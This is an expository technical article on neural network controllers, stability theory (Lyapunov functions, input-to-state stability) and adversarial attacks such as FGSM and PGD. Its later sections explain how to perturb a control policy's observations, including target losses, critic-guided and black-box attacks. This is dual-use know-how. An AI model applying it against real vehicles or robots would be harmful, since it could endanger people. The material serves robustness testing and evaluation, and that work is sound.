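# The Fast Gradient Sign Method on Neural Network Controllers, and Whether Surviving It Implies Closed-Loop Stability

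## Neural network controllers and closed-loop stability

A neural network controller uses a neural network to turn measurements of a physical system, such as a satellite's orientation or the pixels of a camera image, into commands, such as a motor torque or a steering angle. The system responds, the measurements change, and the network computes its next command from the new ones. The first property engineers usually want is stability, meaning that a system starting near its target condition stays near it and settles there.

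Small, deliberately chosen changes to a neural network's input can change its output a great deal. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes such changes in one step, with little computation. Researchers first used it on image classifiers and later applied it to controllers. If a controller keeps working under FGSM, whether that shows anything about its stability depends on how control theory defines stability.

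### Plant, policy and closed loop

Control engineers call the system under control the plant. Its state x is the list of numbers that, together with the commands still to come, determines its future. For a pendulum these are the angle and the angular velocity. In discrete time the plant moves in steps:

x[t+1] = f(x[t], u[t])

Here u[t] is the control action at step t, and f is the plant's dynamics. The policy, or controller, is the function π that determines the action. In the simplest case it receives the state, so u[t] = π(x[t]). More often it receives an observation y[t] = h(x[t]), where h maps the state to the sensor readings. The general model in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) also includes two other inputs, a disturbance that acts on the plant, such as a gust of wind, and noise that acts on the sensors.

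When the sensor is a camera, h maps a physical state to thousands of pixel values and typically has no known formula. *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* (Havens, Keivan and colleagues, 2022) treats this case and also lets the policy use a window of past observations and actions.

Connecting plant and policy gives the closed loop. If the policy receives the state, the action drops out of the description:

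x[t+1] = f(x[t], π(x[t])) = g(x[t])

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) call g the closed-loop map in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. Stability is a property of g, so it depends on both the plant and the policy. Putting the same network on a heavier vehicle changes g, even though the network's weights stay the same.

### Where neural policies come from

Reinforcement learning is one of two common ways to obtain a neural policy. A training program runs the policy many times, usually in a simulator, scores each outcome with a reward, and adjusts the network's weights to increase that reward. *LeLaR* (2025) reports the first demonstration in orbit of an attitude controller (which governs where a satellite points) trained this way. Its developers trained the network entirely in simulation, ran it on the small satellite InnoCube, and compared it with the satellite's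 default controller, a classical proportional-derivative design. The network performed robustly over repeated pointing manoeuvres.

Model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no equations for the plant, needs little prior knowledge but a lot of data. In their overview of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list its closed-loop guarantees as "none intrinsic". A loop trained this way may well be stable, as InnoCube's behaviour suggests, but the training does not prove that it is.

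The other way is imitation. Engineers often have a good controller that is too slow to run on board. The usual example is model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem over a stretch of the future at every step and applies only the first action. A network can learn to reproduce these actions with a fraction of the computation. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) applies the idea to steering, with experiments on a vehicle.

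Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021) illustrate both the training method and its main hazard in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*. They solved an optimal control problem from many random initial states, recorded the optimal action at each state along the way, and trained networks to minimise the mean squared difference from those actions. The plant was an unstable variant of Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, which they reduced to 64 state variables and two control inputs. They measured accuracy on 66,060 test points from 400 fresh trajectories, then simulated 100 closed-loop runs for each controller, starting at the edge of the region that the training data covered.

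Ordinary networks stabilised the plant only when they had high test accuracy, and even some of the very accurate ones failed. In one simulation, the state followed the optimal trajectory closely until about t = 15 and then became unstable. These failures occurred without any adversarial attack. Each test point checks one action at one state, but in the closed loop every small error in the action shifts the next state, and the network then has to act on that shifted state.

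A neural network trained to imitate a controller can inherit its stability guarantee if the controller is designed to tolerate the network's errors. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), the original controller tolerates errors in the action up to a fixed bound. The guarantee carries over to the network if the network's error stays within that bound along the closed-loop trajectory.

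### Definitions of stability

All the definitions start from an equilibrium, a state that the closed loop maps to itself. By convention, the coordinates place it at zero, so g(0) = 0. With a neural policy, this needs checking, because a small error in the network's output at the target state moves the equilibrium away from the target. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting the network's output at the target from its output everywhere.

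**Stability.** Write x₀ for the initial state and ‖x‖ for the size of x. The equilibrium is stable if for every r > 0 there is a d > 0 such that

‖x₀‖ < d implies ‖x[t]‖ < r for all t ≥ 0.

Stability means that the state will stay within any chosen distance of the equilibrium forever, provided that it starts close enough.

**Asymptotic stability.** The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if it is stable and there is also an η > 0 such that

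‖x₀‖ < η implies x[t] → 0 as t → ∞.

An equilibrium is stable if states that start close enough to it stay close, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) gives both definitions for discrete-time systems.

Asymptotic stability requires an equilibrium to be stable and nearby trajectories to converge to it, and neither condition implies the other. A frictionless pendulum hanging straight down is stable, but after a push it swings for ever. Trajectories can also converge to an unstable equilibrium. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, describe a system in the plane in which every trajectory, except the one that stays at the origin, converges to the same point on the unit circle.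 Motion around the circle goes only one way, so a state that starts just past the point must travel all the way round to reach it, however small the initial gap.

**Region of attraction.** This is the set of initial states from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium:

R = {x₀ : x[t] → 0 as t → ∞}

If R contains every possible state and the equilibrium is stable, the loop is globally asymptotically stable. Otherwise, a claim of stability is informative only with an estimate of R, since even a tiny neighbourhood satisfies the definition of asymptotic stability.

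**Boundedness under bounded disturbances.** The definitions so far concern a loop that nothing disturbs after the start. Now let a disturbance w[t] act at every step. The loop is input-to-state stable if

‖x[t]‖ ≤ β(‖x₀‖, t) + γ(W),

where W is the largest size that the disturbance ever reaches. The term β depends on the initial state and fades to zero with time. The term γ is zero when W is zero and grows with W. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) states the condition for discrete time. Olucak and Cunis (2026), in *Input-to-state Stable Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Realtime Feasibility*, spell out the meaning: without a disturbance, or with one that dies away, the loop is asymptotically stable, and under a persistent bounded disturbance the state ends up in a set whose size depends on the bound.

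**Lyapunov function.** Checking any of these definitions directly would mean following infinitely many trajectories for an infinite time. A Lyapunov function avoids that. It is a continuous function V of the state with

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for x ≠ 0, and V(g(x)) − V(x) < 0 for x ≠ 0.

V is like stored energy that the loop drains at every step, so the state must approach the equilibrium. The last inequality involves a single step of the plant, but it constrains all future steps because it holds at every state in the region. To use it to estimate the region of attraction, Li and colleagues require a set S around the equilibrium to be forward invariant, which means that a state that starts in S stays there. They also require V to shrink by at least a fixed fraction κ > 0 at each step, V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), everywhere in S. Every state in S then converges to the equilibrium.

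Failing to find such a function proves nothing about the loop's stability. Dahleh and colleagues take a pendulum with friction and try its physical energy as V. The energy stops falling whenever the pendulum is momentarily at rest, so this V directly proves only stability. The pendulum does settle, though, and a different V proves asymptotic stability. Detailleur and colleagues point out that deciding whether a loop is asymptotically stable is in general NP-hard, even when the network has a single neuron, which means no known algorithm solves all such problems efficiently.

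### A plant with one state variable

Take the plant

x[t+1] = 1.2x[t] + u[t].

With no control (u = 0), the state grows by 20% at every step, so after 20 steps it is about 38 times its initial size. It diverges from every initial state except zero.

Now let the policy be u = −kx, which amounts to a neural network with one weight and no hidden layer. The number k is the gain, and it sets how hard the policy pushes back. The closed loop becomes

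x[t+1] = (1.2 − k)x[t], and so x[t] = (1.2 − k)ᵗ x₀.

The state shrinks to zero exactly when the factor 1.2 − k lies strictly between −1 and 1, or 0.2 < k < 2.2. This is the one-dimensional case of a general rule that Dahleh and colleagues derive for discrete-time linear plants, which requires all eigenvalues of the closed loop to have magnitude below 1.

| Gain k | Factor 1.2 − k | What the state does |
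|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | Diverges |
| 0.2 | 1 | Stays where it started |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | Halves at every step |
| 1.2 | 0 | Reaches zero in one step |
| 1.7 | −0.5 | Halves and changes sign at every step |
| 2.2 | −1 | Flips between two values for ever |
| 2.5 | −1.3 | Diverges, changing sign at every step |

At the endpoints, 0.2 and 2.2, the loop is stable but not asymptotically stable. Above 2.2 the policy overcorrects, and each correction leaves a larger error than the one before.

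We can prove the same result without solving for x[t] by using the function V(x) = x². Each step multiplies V by (1.2 − k)², which is below 1 exactly when k lies in the stable range. For k = 0.7 the multiplier is 0.25, so V falls by three quarters at each step.

Adding a disturbance of size at most W to the right-hand side gives, for any gain in the stable range,

|x[t]| ≤ |1.2 − k|ᵗ |x₀| + W/(1 − |1.2 − k|).

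The last term is 2W for k = 0.7 and 10W for k = 0.3. Both loops are asymptotically stable and input-to-state stable, but a disturbance can push the state five times as far in the second.

For this plant the region of attraction is the whole line because nothing limits the action, but real motors have limits. Suppose that k = 0.7 and the action can never exceed 1 in size. At x = 5 the plant moves to 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5, so the largest action just holds it in place. Only states between −5 and 5 still converge to zero. Divergence can be slow to appear. A run that starts at 5.01 has reached only about 5.4 after 20 steps.

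### Three claims about an attacked controller

Suppose a neural policy still performs well when an attacker adds a perturbation δ to its observation. A summary of the results might then contain any of three different claims.

- The policy's output barely moves under attack: π(y + δ) is close to π(y).
- Attacked test runs stayed within limits: with perturbed observations at every step, the state never left a range that the tester considers acceptable.
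- The closed loop is stable.

They are easy to confuse, since "robust" serves as a loose label for all of them. They differ in what they cover.

| Claim | Perturbations | Starting points | Length of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output barely moves | Those that the attack computed | The observations in the test | None: the network runs once on each input |
| Attacked runs stayed within limits | The sequences that the attack computed during the runs | The initial states of the runs | The duration of each run |
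| The loop is asymptotically stable | None after the start | Every state in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium | All future steps |

The claim about the output can be checked without knowing whether the network steers a car or a satellite, because it does not involve the plant. The claim about test runs involves the plant only along the trajectories that the tester simulated. A proof could extend either claim to every perturbation within a budget ε, the largest change allowed in any one input coordinate. That would change only the table's column for perturbations.

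In its basic form, closed-loop stability concerns a loop with clean observations, where only the initial state varies. Input-to-state stability also accounts for perturbations, and it covers every bounded sequence of them, whether or not any attack would compute it.

The claims also differ in time horizon. The region of attraction is defined by a limit as t goes to infinity, which no simulation can reach. Havens and colleagues therefore replace the limit with a check that the state is close to zero at some large final step T. They justify this by noting that engineering systems run for finite periods, but they acknowledge that the check only approximates the true region, and does so poorly if T is too small.

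An FGSM test provides evidence for the first two claims, but a control engineer needs the third. Reaching it requires two inferences, first from surviving this attack to surviving every perturbation of the same size, and then from that to a stable loop. Is the evidence enough to justify either inference, and if not, what else is needed?

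## The fast gradient sign method on a single input

FGSM works on one input to one network at a time. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it for image classifiers, as a way to make adversarial examples with little computation. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that leads the network to a wrong answer.

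### Deriving the perturbation

Let y be the network's input, a list of d numbers, and let J(y) be the loss, which measures how wrong the output is. For a classifier, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A controller needs a different loss because its inputs come without correct labels.

The attacker may add any perturbation δ within the budget ε. This per-coordinate limit is an ℓ∞ budget, and the permitted inputs form a box around y. The attacker looks for the point in the box with the highest loss:

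maximise J(y + δ) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i.

This is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, because the loss can bend in many places inside the box. FGSM therefore replaces the loss with its linear approximation at y. Write aᵢ for the slope of the loss in coordinate i, so that the gradient ∇J(y) is the list of all d slopes. Then

J(y + δ) ≈ J(y) + a₁δ₁ + a₂δ₂ + … + a_dδ_d.

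Each term contains only one coordinate of δ, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. The term aᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as aᵢ, and it then equals ε|aᵢ|. Doing this in every coordinate gives the FGSM perturbation:

η = ε · sign(∇J(y)).

The predicted rise in the loss is ε‖∇J(y)‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes (the ℓ1 norm of the gradient). A coordinate with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a steep slope. Unless some slope is exactly zero, the attacked input y + η is a corner of the box.

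Backpropagation, which also computes gradients for training, finds all d slopes in one backward pass through the network. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that the attack needs only one call to backpropagation. They also warn that the resulting input is not guaranteed to fool the network.

For a linear function, the approximation is exact. If the output is w₁y₁ + … + w_dy_d + b, the slopes are the weights, and FGSM moves the output by exactly ε‖w‖₁, the most that any perturbation in the box can move it. For example, with the one-weight policy u = −0.7x and ε = 0.01, the attack changes the action by 0.007.

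FGSM is also exact for logistic regression, a classifier that passes a weighted sum through a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve always rises, so the worst perturbation for the sum is also the worst for the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

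Many deep networks are nearly linear over short distances. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attribute the method's success to the surprisingly large linear pieces in the functions that deep models often learn.

### Budgets in other norms

The ℓ∞ budget allows a small change to every coordinate. An attacker might instead be allowed a few large changes, or be limited by the perturbation's overall length. Huang and colleagues derive a version of FGSM for each case and set the budgets so that a perturbation of size ε in every coordinate exactly reaches the limit of each one.

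| Budget | Best perturbation under the linear approximation | Change in a linear output |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞: each coordinate at most ε | ε · sign(∇J) | ε‖w‖₁ |
| ℓ2: length at most ε√d | ε√d · ∇J / ‖∇J‖₂ | ε√d‖w‖₂ |
| ℓ1: sum of absolute changes at most εd | The whole budget on the coordinates with the steepest slopes | εd · max\|wᵢ\| |

The last entry assumes that a single coordinate can change by the full budget. A pixel cannot go beyond black or white, so on images the ℓ1 attack pushes the pixel with the steepest slope to its limit, then moves to the pixel with the next steepest.

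The table follows a general rule, stated as a lemma in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018). To first order, an attack of size ε in the ℓp norm raises the loss by ε times the gradient's ℓq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. With matched budgets, the three attacks change a linear output equally if all the weights have the same magnitude. Otherwise the ℓ1 attack changes it most and the ℓ∞ attack changes it least.

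### The linearity explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples come from the near-linearity of neural networks, whereas the common guess at the time was that they came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. If a linear function has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, FGSM moves its output by εmn. Each input changes by at most ε, but the change in the output grows with n, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because designers choose nearly linear components that make training easy.

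Their main results used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Maxout networks are deep networks built from piecewise-linear units, and the softmax classifier is a linear model for several classes.

| Classifier | Data | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
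| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the pixel range, and a change that large is visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, so people can still read the digits.

Adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data, cut the maxout network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped. The error rate was 86.2% after training with noise that added or subtracted ε at random in each pixel, and 90.4% after training with noise drawn uniformly from −ε to ε for each pixel.

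Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) list local linearity alongside several rival explanations, such as reliance on features that predict the class well but are easy to disturb. They propose that the images a network confidently assigns to a class spread over far more dimensions than natural images of that class, so almost any image lies close to one that the network would confidently put in another class. In a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, the images confidently assigned to a class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of a class occupy about 20.

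FGSM can work whichever explanation is right, as long as the loss is roughly linear across the box. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of a network's loss gradient almost determined how vulnerable it was, regardless of training method. Across a larger box, the loss can deviate more from linear.

### Many inputs and few inputs

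Random noise is the natural comparison for any attack. Suppose that a coin flip decides, for each coordinate, whether to add or subtract ε. A linear output then moves by zero on average, with a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Under FGSM it moves by ε‖w‖₁. The advantage of the attack over noise is therefore

‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂,

which is always between 1 and √d. It equals 1 when only one weight differs from zero and √d when all weights have the same size. The budget ε cancels out.

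Take first a linear function of 1,000 inputs, each with weight 0.05, and let ε = 0.01. FGSM moves the output by

0.01 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 0.5.

With random signs, the change in the output has a standard deviation of 0.01 × 0.05 × √1,000, or about 0.016. FGSM moves the output about 32 times as far as a typical random perturbation. Testing more random perturbations would not produce one that moves the output as far, since the chance that 1,000 random signs all push it the same way is negligible.

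Now take a linear controller with four state variables and gains of 1, 1.5, 20 and 3. The states could be the position and speed of a cart that balances a pole, followed by the pole's angle and angular velocity. With the same ε, FGSM moves the action by

0.01 × (1 + 1.5 + 20 + 3) = 0.255.

Random signs give a standard deviation of 0.01 × √(1² + 1.5² + 20² + 3²), or about 0.203. The attack's advantage has shrunk to a factor of 1.26 because the gain of 20 dominates both sums. Four coordinates allow only 16 combinations of signs, and two of them move the action by the full 0.255, one in each direction. Even the weakest moves it by 0.145. A short run of random tests would find the worst case here, so surviving FGSM adds almost nothing to surviving noise. The noise still moves the action substantially, so FGSM's small advantage does not mean that the controller is insensitive.

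The choice of norm matters more for this controller than the choice between noise and attack. With matched budgets, the ℓ2 version of the attack moves the action by 0.406 and the ℓ1 version by 0.8, because both can concentrate the perturbation on the state with the large gain. For the function with 1,000 equal weights, the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 versions all move the output by 0.5.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proved that, for linear classifiers, the length of random noise must exceed that of the shortest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √d before the noise is likely to change the answer. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) covers attackers who can optimise only within m randomly chosen directions. The factor becomes √(d/m), so an attacker who controls 1% of the directions needs a perturbation about ten times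 as long as the shortest one.

The absolute effect of FGSM also grows with the number of inputs n, but more slowly than Goodfellow and colleagues predicted. Their formula εmn gives growth proportional to n if the average weight m stays fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that the usual way of setting a network's initial weights makes them shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the effect grows in proportion to √n. To check whether this holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained networks at each size. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient did grow in proportion to √n. Stronger adversarial training weakened this growth and eventually removed it.

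Copied pixels add no new detail, so real high-resolution images might have given different results. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) scaled high-resolution photographs down in stages. Across many network designs, the distortion needed for a given success rate fell as resolution rose. They do not establish whether the cause is the geometry and the data or the networks' architecture.

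Controllers vary widely in input size. The game-playing policies that Huang and colleagues attacked take four images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so for a linear function of that size FGSM's advantage over random signs could reach 168. The limit is 8 for the 64 state variables of the fluid-flow model that Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues controlled, and 2 for four state variables. A trained network is not linear, so these figures are only a guide, but they indicate that FGSM is a much harsher test than noise for a camera image and may not be for a handful of state variables.

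### Projected gradient descent

FGSM computes the slopes once, at the clean input, and then moves straight to a corner of the box. If the slopes change along the way, the move can overshoot. Suppose the input is a single number, the loss after a change δ is δ − δ², and ε = 1. The slope at δ = 0 is 1, so FGSM moves to δ = 1, where the loss is 0, the same as at the clean input. The highest loss, 0.25, is at δ = 0.5.

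Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard attack. With an ℓ∞ budget, it works as follows.

1. Choose a random starting perturbation δ inside the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at y + δ.
3. Add α · sign(∇J(y + δ)) to δ, where the step size α is smaller than ε.
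4. Project δ back into the box by clipping every coordinate to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Repeat from the second step for a fixed number of steps K.

In one line, the update is

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇J(y + δ)), −ε, ε).

PGD tries to increase the loss, and "descent" in its name refers to descending the negative of the loss. If PGD starts at zero and takes a single step with α = ε, it is identical to FGSM. In the example above, PGD starting from zero with steps of 0.25 reaches δ = 0.5 after two steps and stops there because the slope is zero.

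Kurakin and colleagues had earlier used the same scheme without the random start and called it the "basic iterative method". They changed each pixel by 1 on the 0 to 255 scale at every step. For a budget of 8, their rule gives ten steps, enough for a pixel to reach the edge of the box and move back slightly.

With random starts, the attacker can run PGD from several points and keep the most damaging perturbation. Each step requires one gradient computation, so K steps from each of R starts require KR, while FGSM requires one. Mądry and colleagues trained networks against PGD and then attacked them at different levels of effort. The budget was 0.3 with steps of 0.01 for MNIST, and 8 with steps of 2 for CIFAR-10, whose pixels range from 0 to 255.

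| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 7 | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% | – |

On CIFAR-10, about one image in ten survived FGSM but not 20 steps of PGD. The difference on MNIST was smaller and took far more computation to find.

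Even PGD finds only local maxima, points where no small step increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points with very similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

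### One-step attacks in tests from 2025 and 2026

The usual score for a classifier under attack is its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs for which no perturbation within the budget produces a wrong answer. Computing it exactly is usually intractable, as *NERO-Net* (2026) explains, so researchers run attacks and count the inputs that the classifier still gets right. Salvatore and colleagues note that this count can only overstate the true value, since a stronger attack might cause errors on some of those inputs.

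FGSM overstates robustness more than PGD does, so its result is most informative when the model fails. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), a model that fails against FGSM is not meaningfully robust, and PGD is the standard reference attack. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) attributes FGSM's weakness to its fixed step of size ε, which leaves most of the box of allowed perturbations unexplored.

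The public ranking RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that does not include FGSM. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), the set consists of two versions of PGD with different losses and two existing attacks, FAB and Square. Square needs no gradients. The PGD versions adjust their own step size because a fixed one is suboptimal, as *SDM* (2026) notes. Automatic settings also make a badly configured test less likely. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that many models that had looked reliable lost much of their accuracy under AutoAttack.

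Researchers still use FGSM, which takes little compute, as a component of larger tests. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses it as the main gradient-based test in an auditing task for AI agents, where it is only one part of a combined security score. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses it with PGD to score image classifiers. Two of the set-ups compared improved under FGSM and PGD but not under AutoAttack, although the differences were not statistically significant.

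The method's speed is a bigger advantage in training, which needs fresh attacks for every batch of data. In the *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a strong form of PGD training reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 after about 7,000 seconds. Three refined one-step methods came close to or exceeded 50% in a third to a half of that time. The benchmark uses PGD and AutoAttack to score all the networks, including those trained on one-step attacks.

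Studies of control and driving vary in how much they rely on the one-step attack. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) presents FGSM as the foundation but uses PGD as the main attack in its experiments. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) applies both to the voltage readings of a learned power-grid controller, with 20 steps for PGD. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two variants of FGSM against random perturbations on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The random baseline is especially useful there because the robot's observation has only 17 coordinates, so FGSM could move a linear policy's action at most about four times as far as random signs typically would.

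## Applying the attack to a control policy

A tester attacks a controller by running FGSM on the observation at every control step and giving the policy the perturbed version. The formula is the same as for a single image, but the attack needs a loss that works without correct labels, and the network's output controls the plant.

### One attacked control step

Suppose that the attacker can alter the policy's input and nothing else. Each step then runs as follows.

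1. The plant is in state x[t], and the sensors produce the observation y[t] = h(x[t]).
2. The attacker computes the gradient of a chosen loss J at y[t], by backpropagation through the policy.
3. The attacker adds δ[t] = ε · sign(∇J(y[t])) to the observation.
4. The policy computes its action from the result: u[t] = π(y[t] + δ[t]).
5. The plant moves on from its true state: x[t+1] = f(x[t], u[t]).

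The perturbation changes only the policy's observation, so it affects the plant only through the action. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) base their formal model on this separation between the observed state and the plant's true state. They give the example of a car that plans its route from a wrong GPS position and may crash into a wall.

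The policy u = −0.7y controls the plant x[t+1] = 1.2x[t] + u[t], where y is the measured state, x = 1 and ε = 0.1. The attacker wants the policy to correct too little, so the loss that FGSM increases is the action u. The slope of this loss with respect to y is −0.7, so FGSM lowers the reading from 1 to 0.9. The policy then outputs −0.63 instead of −0.7, and the following step starts from a state of 0.57 instead of 0.5.

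With fixed network weights, FGSM always gives the same perturbation for the same observation. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fixed attacker and a fixed policy merge into a single policy. The attacked loop therefore has a closed-loop map of its own,

g_ε(x) = f(x, π(h(x) + δ(h(x)))).

An attacked test run is a trajectory of g_ε, not of the map g whose stability is in question.

### Points of attack and levels of access

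*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng et al., 2019) sorts attacks by the part of the control loop they alter. Observation attacks change the numbers that reach the policy, for instance through malicious software in a camera's image processing or interference with a wireless link. Action attacks change the command on its way to the motor. Attacks on the dynamics change f itself, for example by altering the road surface or a robot's weight distribution. FGSM on a policy is an observation attack, so surviving it gives no direct evidence of how the policy handles altered commands or an altered plant.

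Attackers also differ in what they know about the network. A white-box attacker has its architecture and weights, so they can compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and has to find a gradient some other way.

| What the attacker has | Where the gradient comes from |
|---|---|
| Architecture and weights | Backpropagation through the policy |
| The training environment | Backpropagation through a substitute policy trained on the same task |
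| Answers to queries | A substitute trained to imitate the answers, or finite differences |

The finite-difference method nudges each input up and down in turn and records how the loss changes. It needs two queries per input, or 56,448 per step for an Atari policy with 28,224 inputs. Xiao and colleagues class it as too slow for real-time use on images. For a controller with four state variables, it needs only eight queries per step, so hiding the weights of a small controller gives it little protection.

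Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, assume an attacker with even less to work with, namely recordings of safe behaviour and a similar environment to practise in. In their simulations, 20 recorded episodes per controller were enough for the attack. They used such data to train a score for unsafe states, a substitute policy and a model that predicts the next observation, then ran PGD through all three.

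Another test used a small wheeled robot driving round an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked segments, but in none of the 20 unattacked segments from the same sessions and none of the 5 segments with random perturbations of the same budget. The attack changed the compressed numbers that the robot's software computes from the camera image, so a real attacker would need access to that software.

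A tester who owns the controller has no reason to rely on black-box attacks. White-box attacks are usually stronger, and a controller may survive a black-box attack only because the substitute model was a poor copy.

### Replacing the classification loss

Huang and colleagues solved the problem of the missing label by treating the policy's own preferred action as the correct one. Suppose that the policy gives each action a a probability π(a|y), and let a* be the most probable action at the clean observation. The loss is the cross-entropy

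J(y + δ) = −log π(a*|y + δ),

with a* held fixed. Increasing it makes the policy less likely to choose a*.

*Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing reinforcement learning policies, says this amounts to assuming that the attacked policy is optimal. If it isn't, the attack can improve the policy's performance. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) attacked a policy that had learned little more than random behaviour in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing task. Its score was 28% higher under FGSM than without an attack. They explain that small perturbations sometimes acted as useful noise, and they warn against interpreting the result as robustness.

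This cross-entropy treats all the other actions alike. For a discretised steering command, a slightly different angle counts as much as full lock. An attacker who cares about the difference can choose a target action u° and move the policy towards it:

δ = −ε · sign(∇‖π(y) − u°‖²).

The minus sign is there because the attacker wants to reduce the distance. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, the target is the action with the lowest Q-value. A Q-value estimates the total future reward after taking a given action now and following the policy afterward.

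Many algorithms for continuous control train a separate network, the critic, to estimate Q-values. The attacker can use it directly and look for the observation that leads to the action with the worst estimated future. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, this attack has the name FGM_QAC. It limits the perturbation's length to η and follows the gradient of the critic's estimate q:

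δ = −η · ∇q(y°, π(y)) / ‖∇q(y°, π(y))‖₂.

Here y° is the clean observation, which the attack holds constant when it computes the gradient, so that only the effect through the action counts. Otherwise, the attacker might find an observation that lowers the critic's estimate without changing the action. By the chain rule, the gradient combines how strongly the action responds to each input with how much the action affects future reward.

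A one-step attack can use the critic to account for later consequences, but only as accurately as the critic predicts them. Zhang and colleagues found that relying on the critic from training can be suboptimal or impractical, and they designed two attacks that do not need it.

### Losses with a zero gradient

If the gradient is zero, so is its sign, and FGSM adds no perturbation. The tester then runs the controller on unperturbed inputs and records that it survived the attack. Whether the gradient is zero depends on the loss.

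| Loss | Gradient at the clean observation |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, with action probabilities | Usually not zero |
| Cross-entropy, with a single chosen action as output | Zero almost everywhere |
| Squared distance from the clean action | Exactly zero |
| Squared distance to a different target action | Usually not zero |
| The critic's estimate | Usually not zero |

A deep Q-network (DQN) computes a Q-value for each available action, and the policy takes the action with the highest Q-value. A tiny change in the observation changes the Q-values but almost never changes which one is highest. The chosen action is therefore constant within regions of observations, and its gradient is zero except at the boundaries between them.

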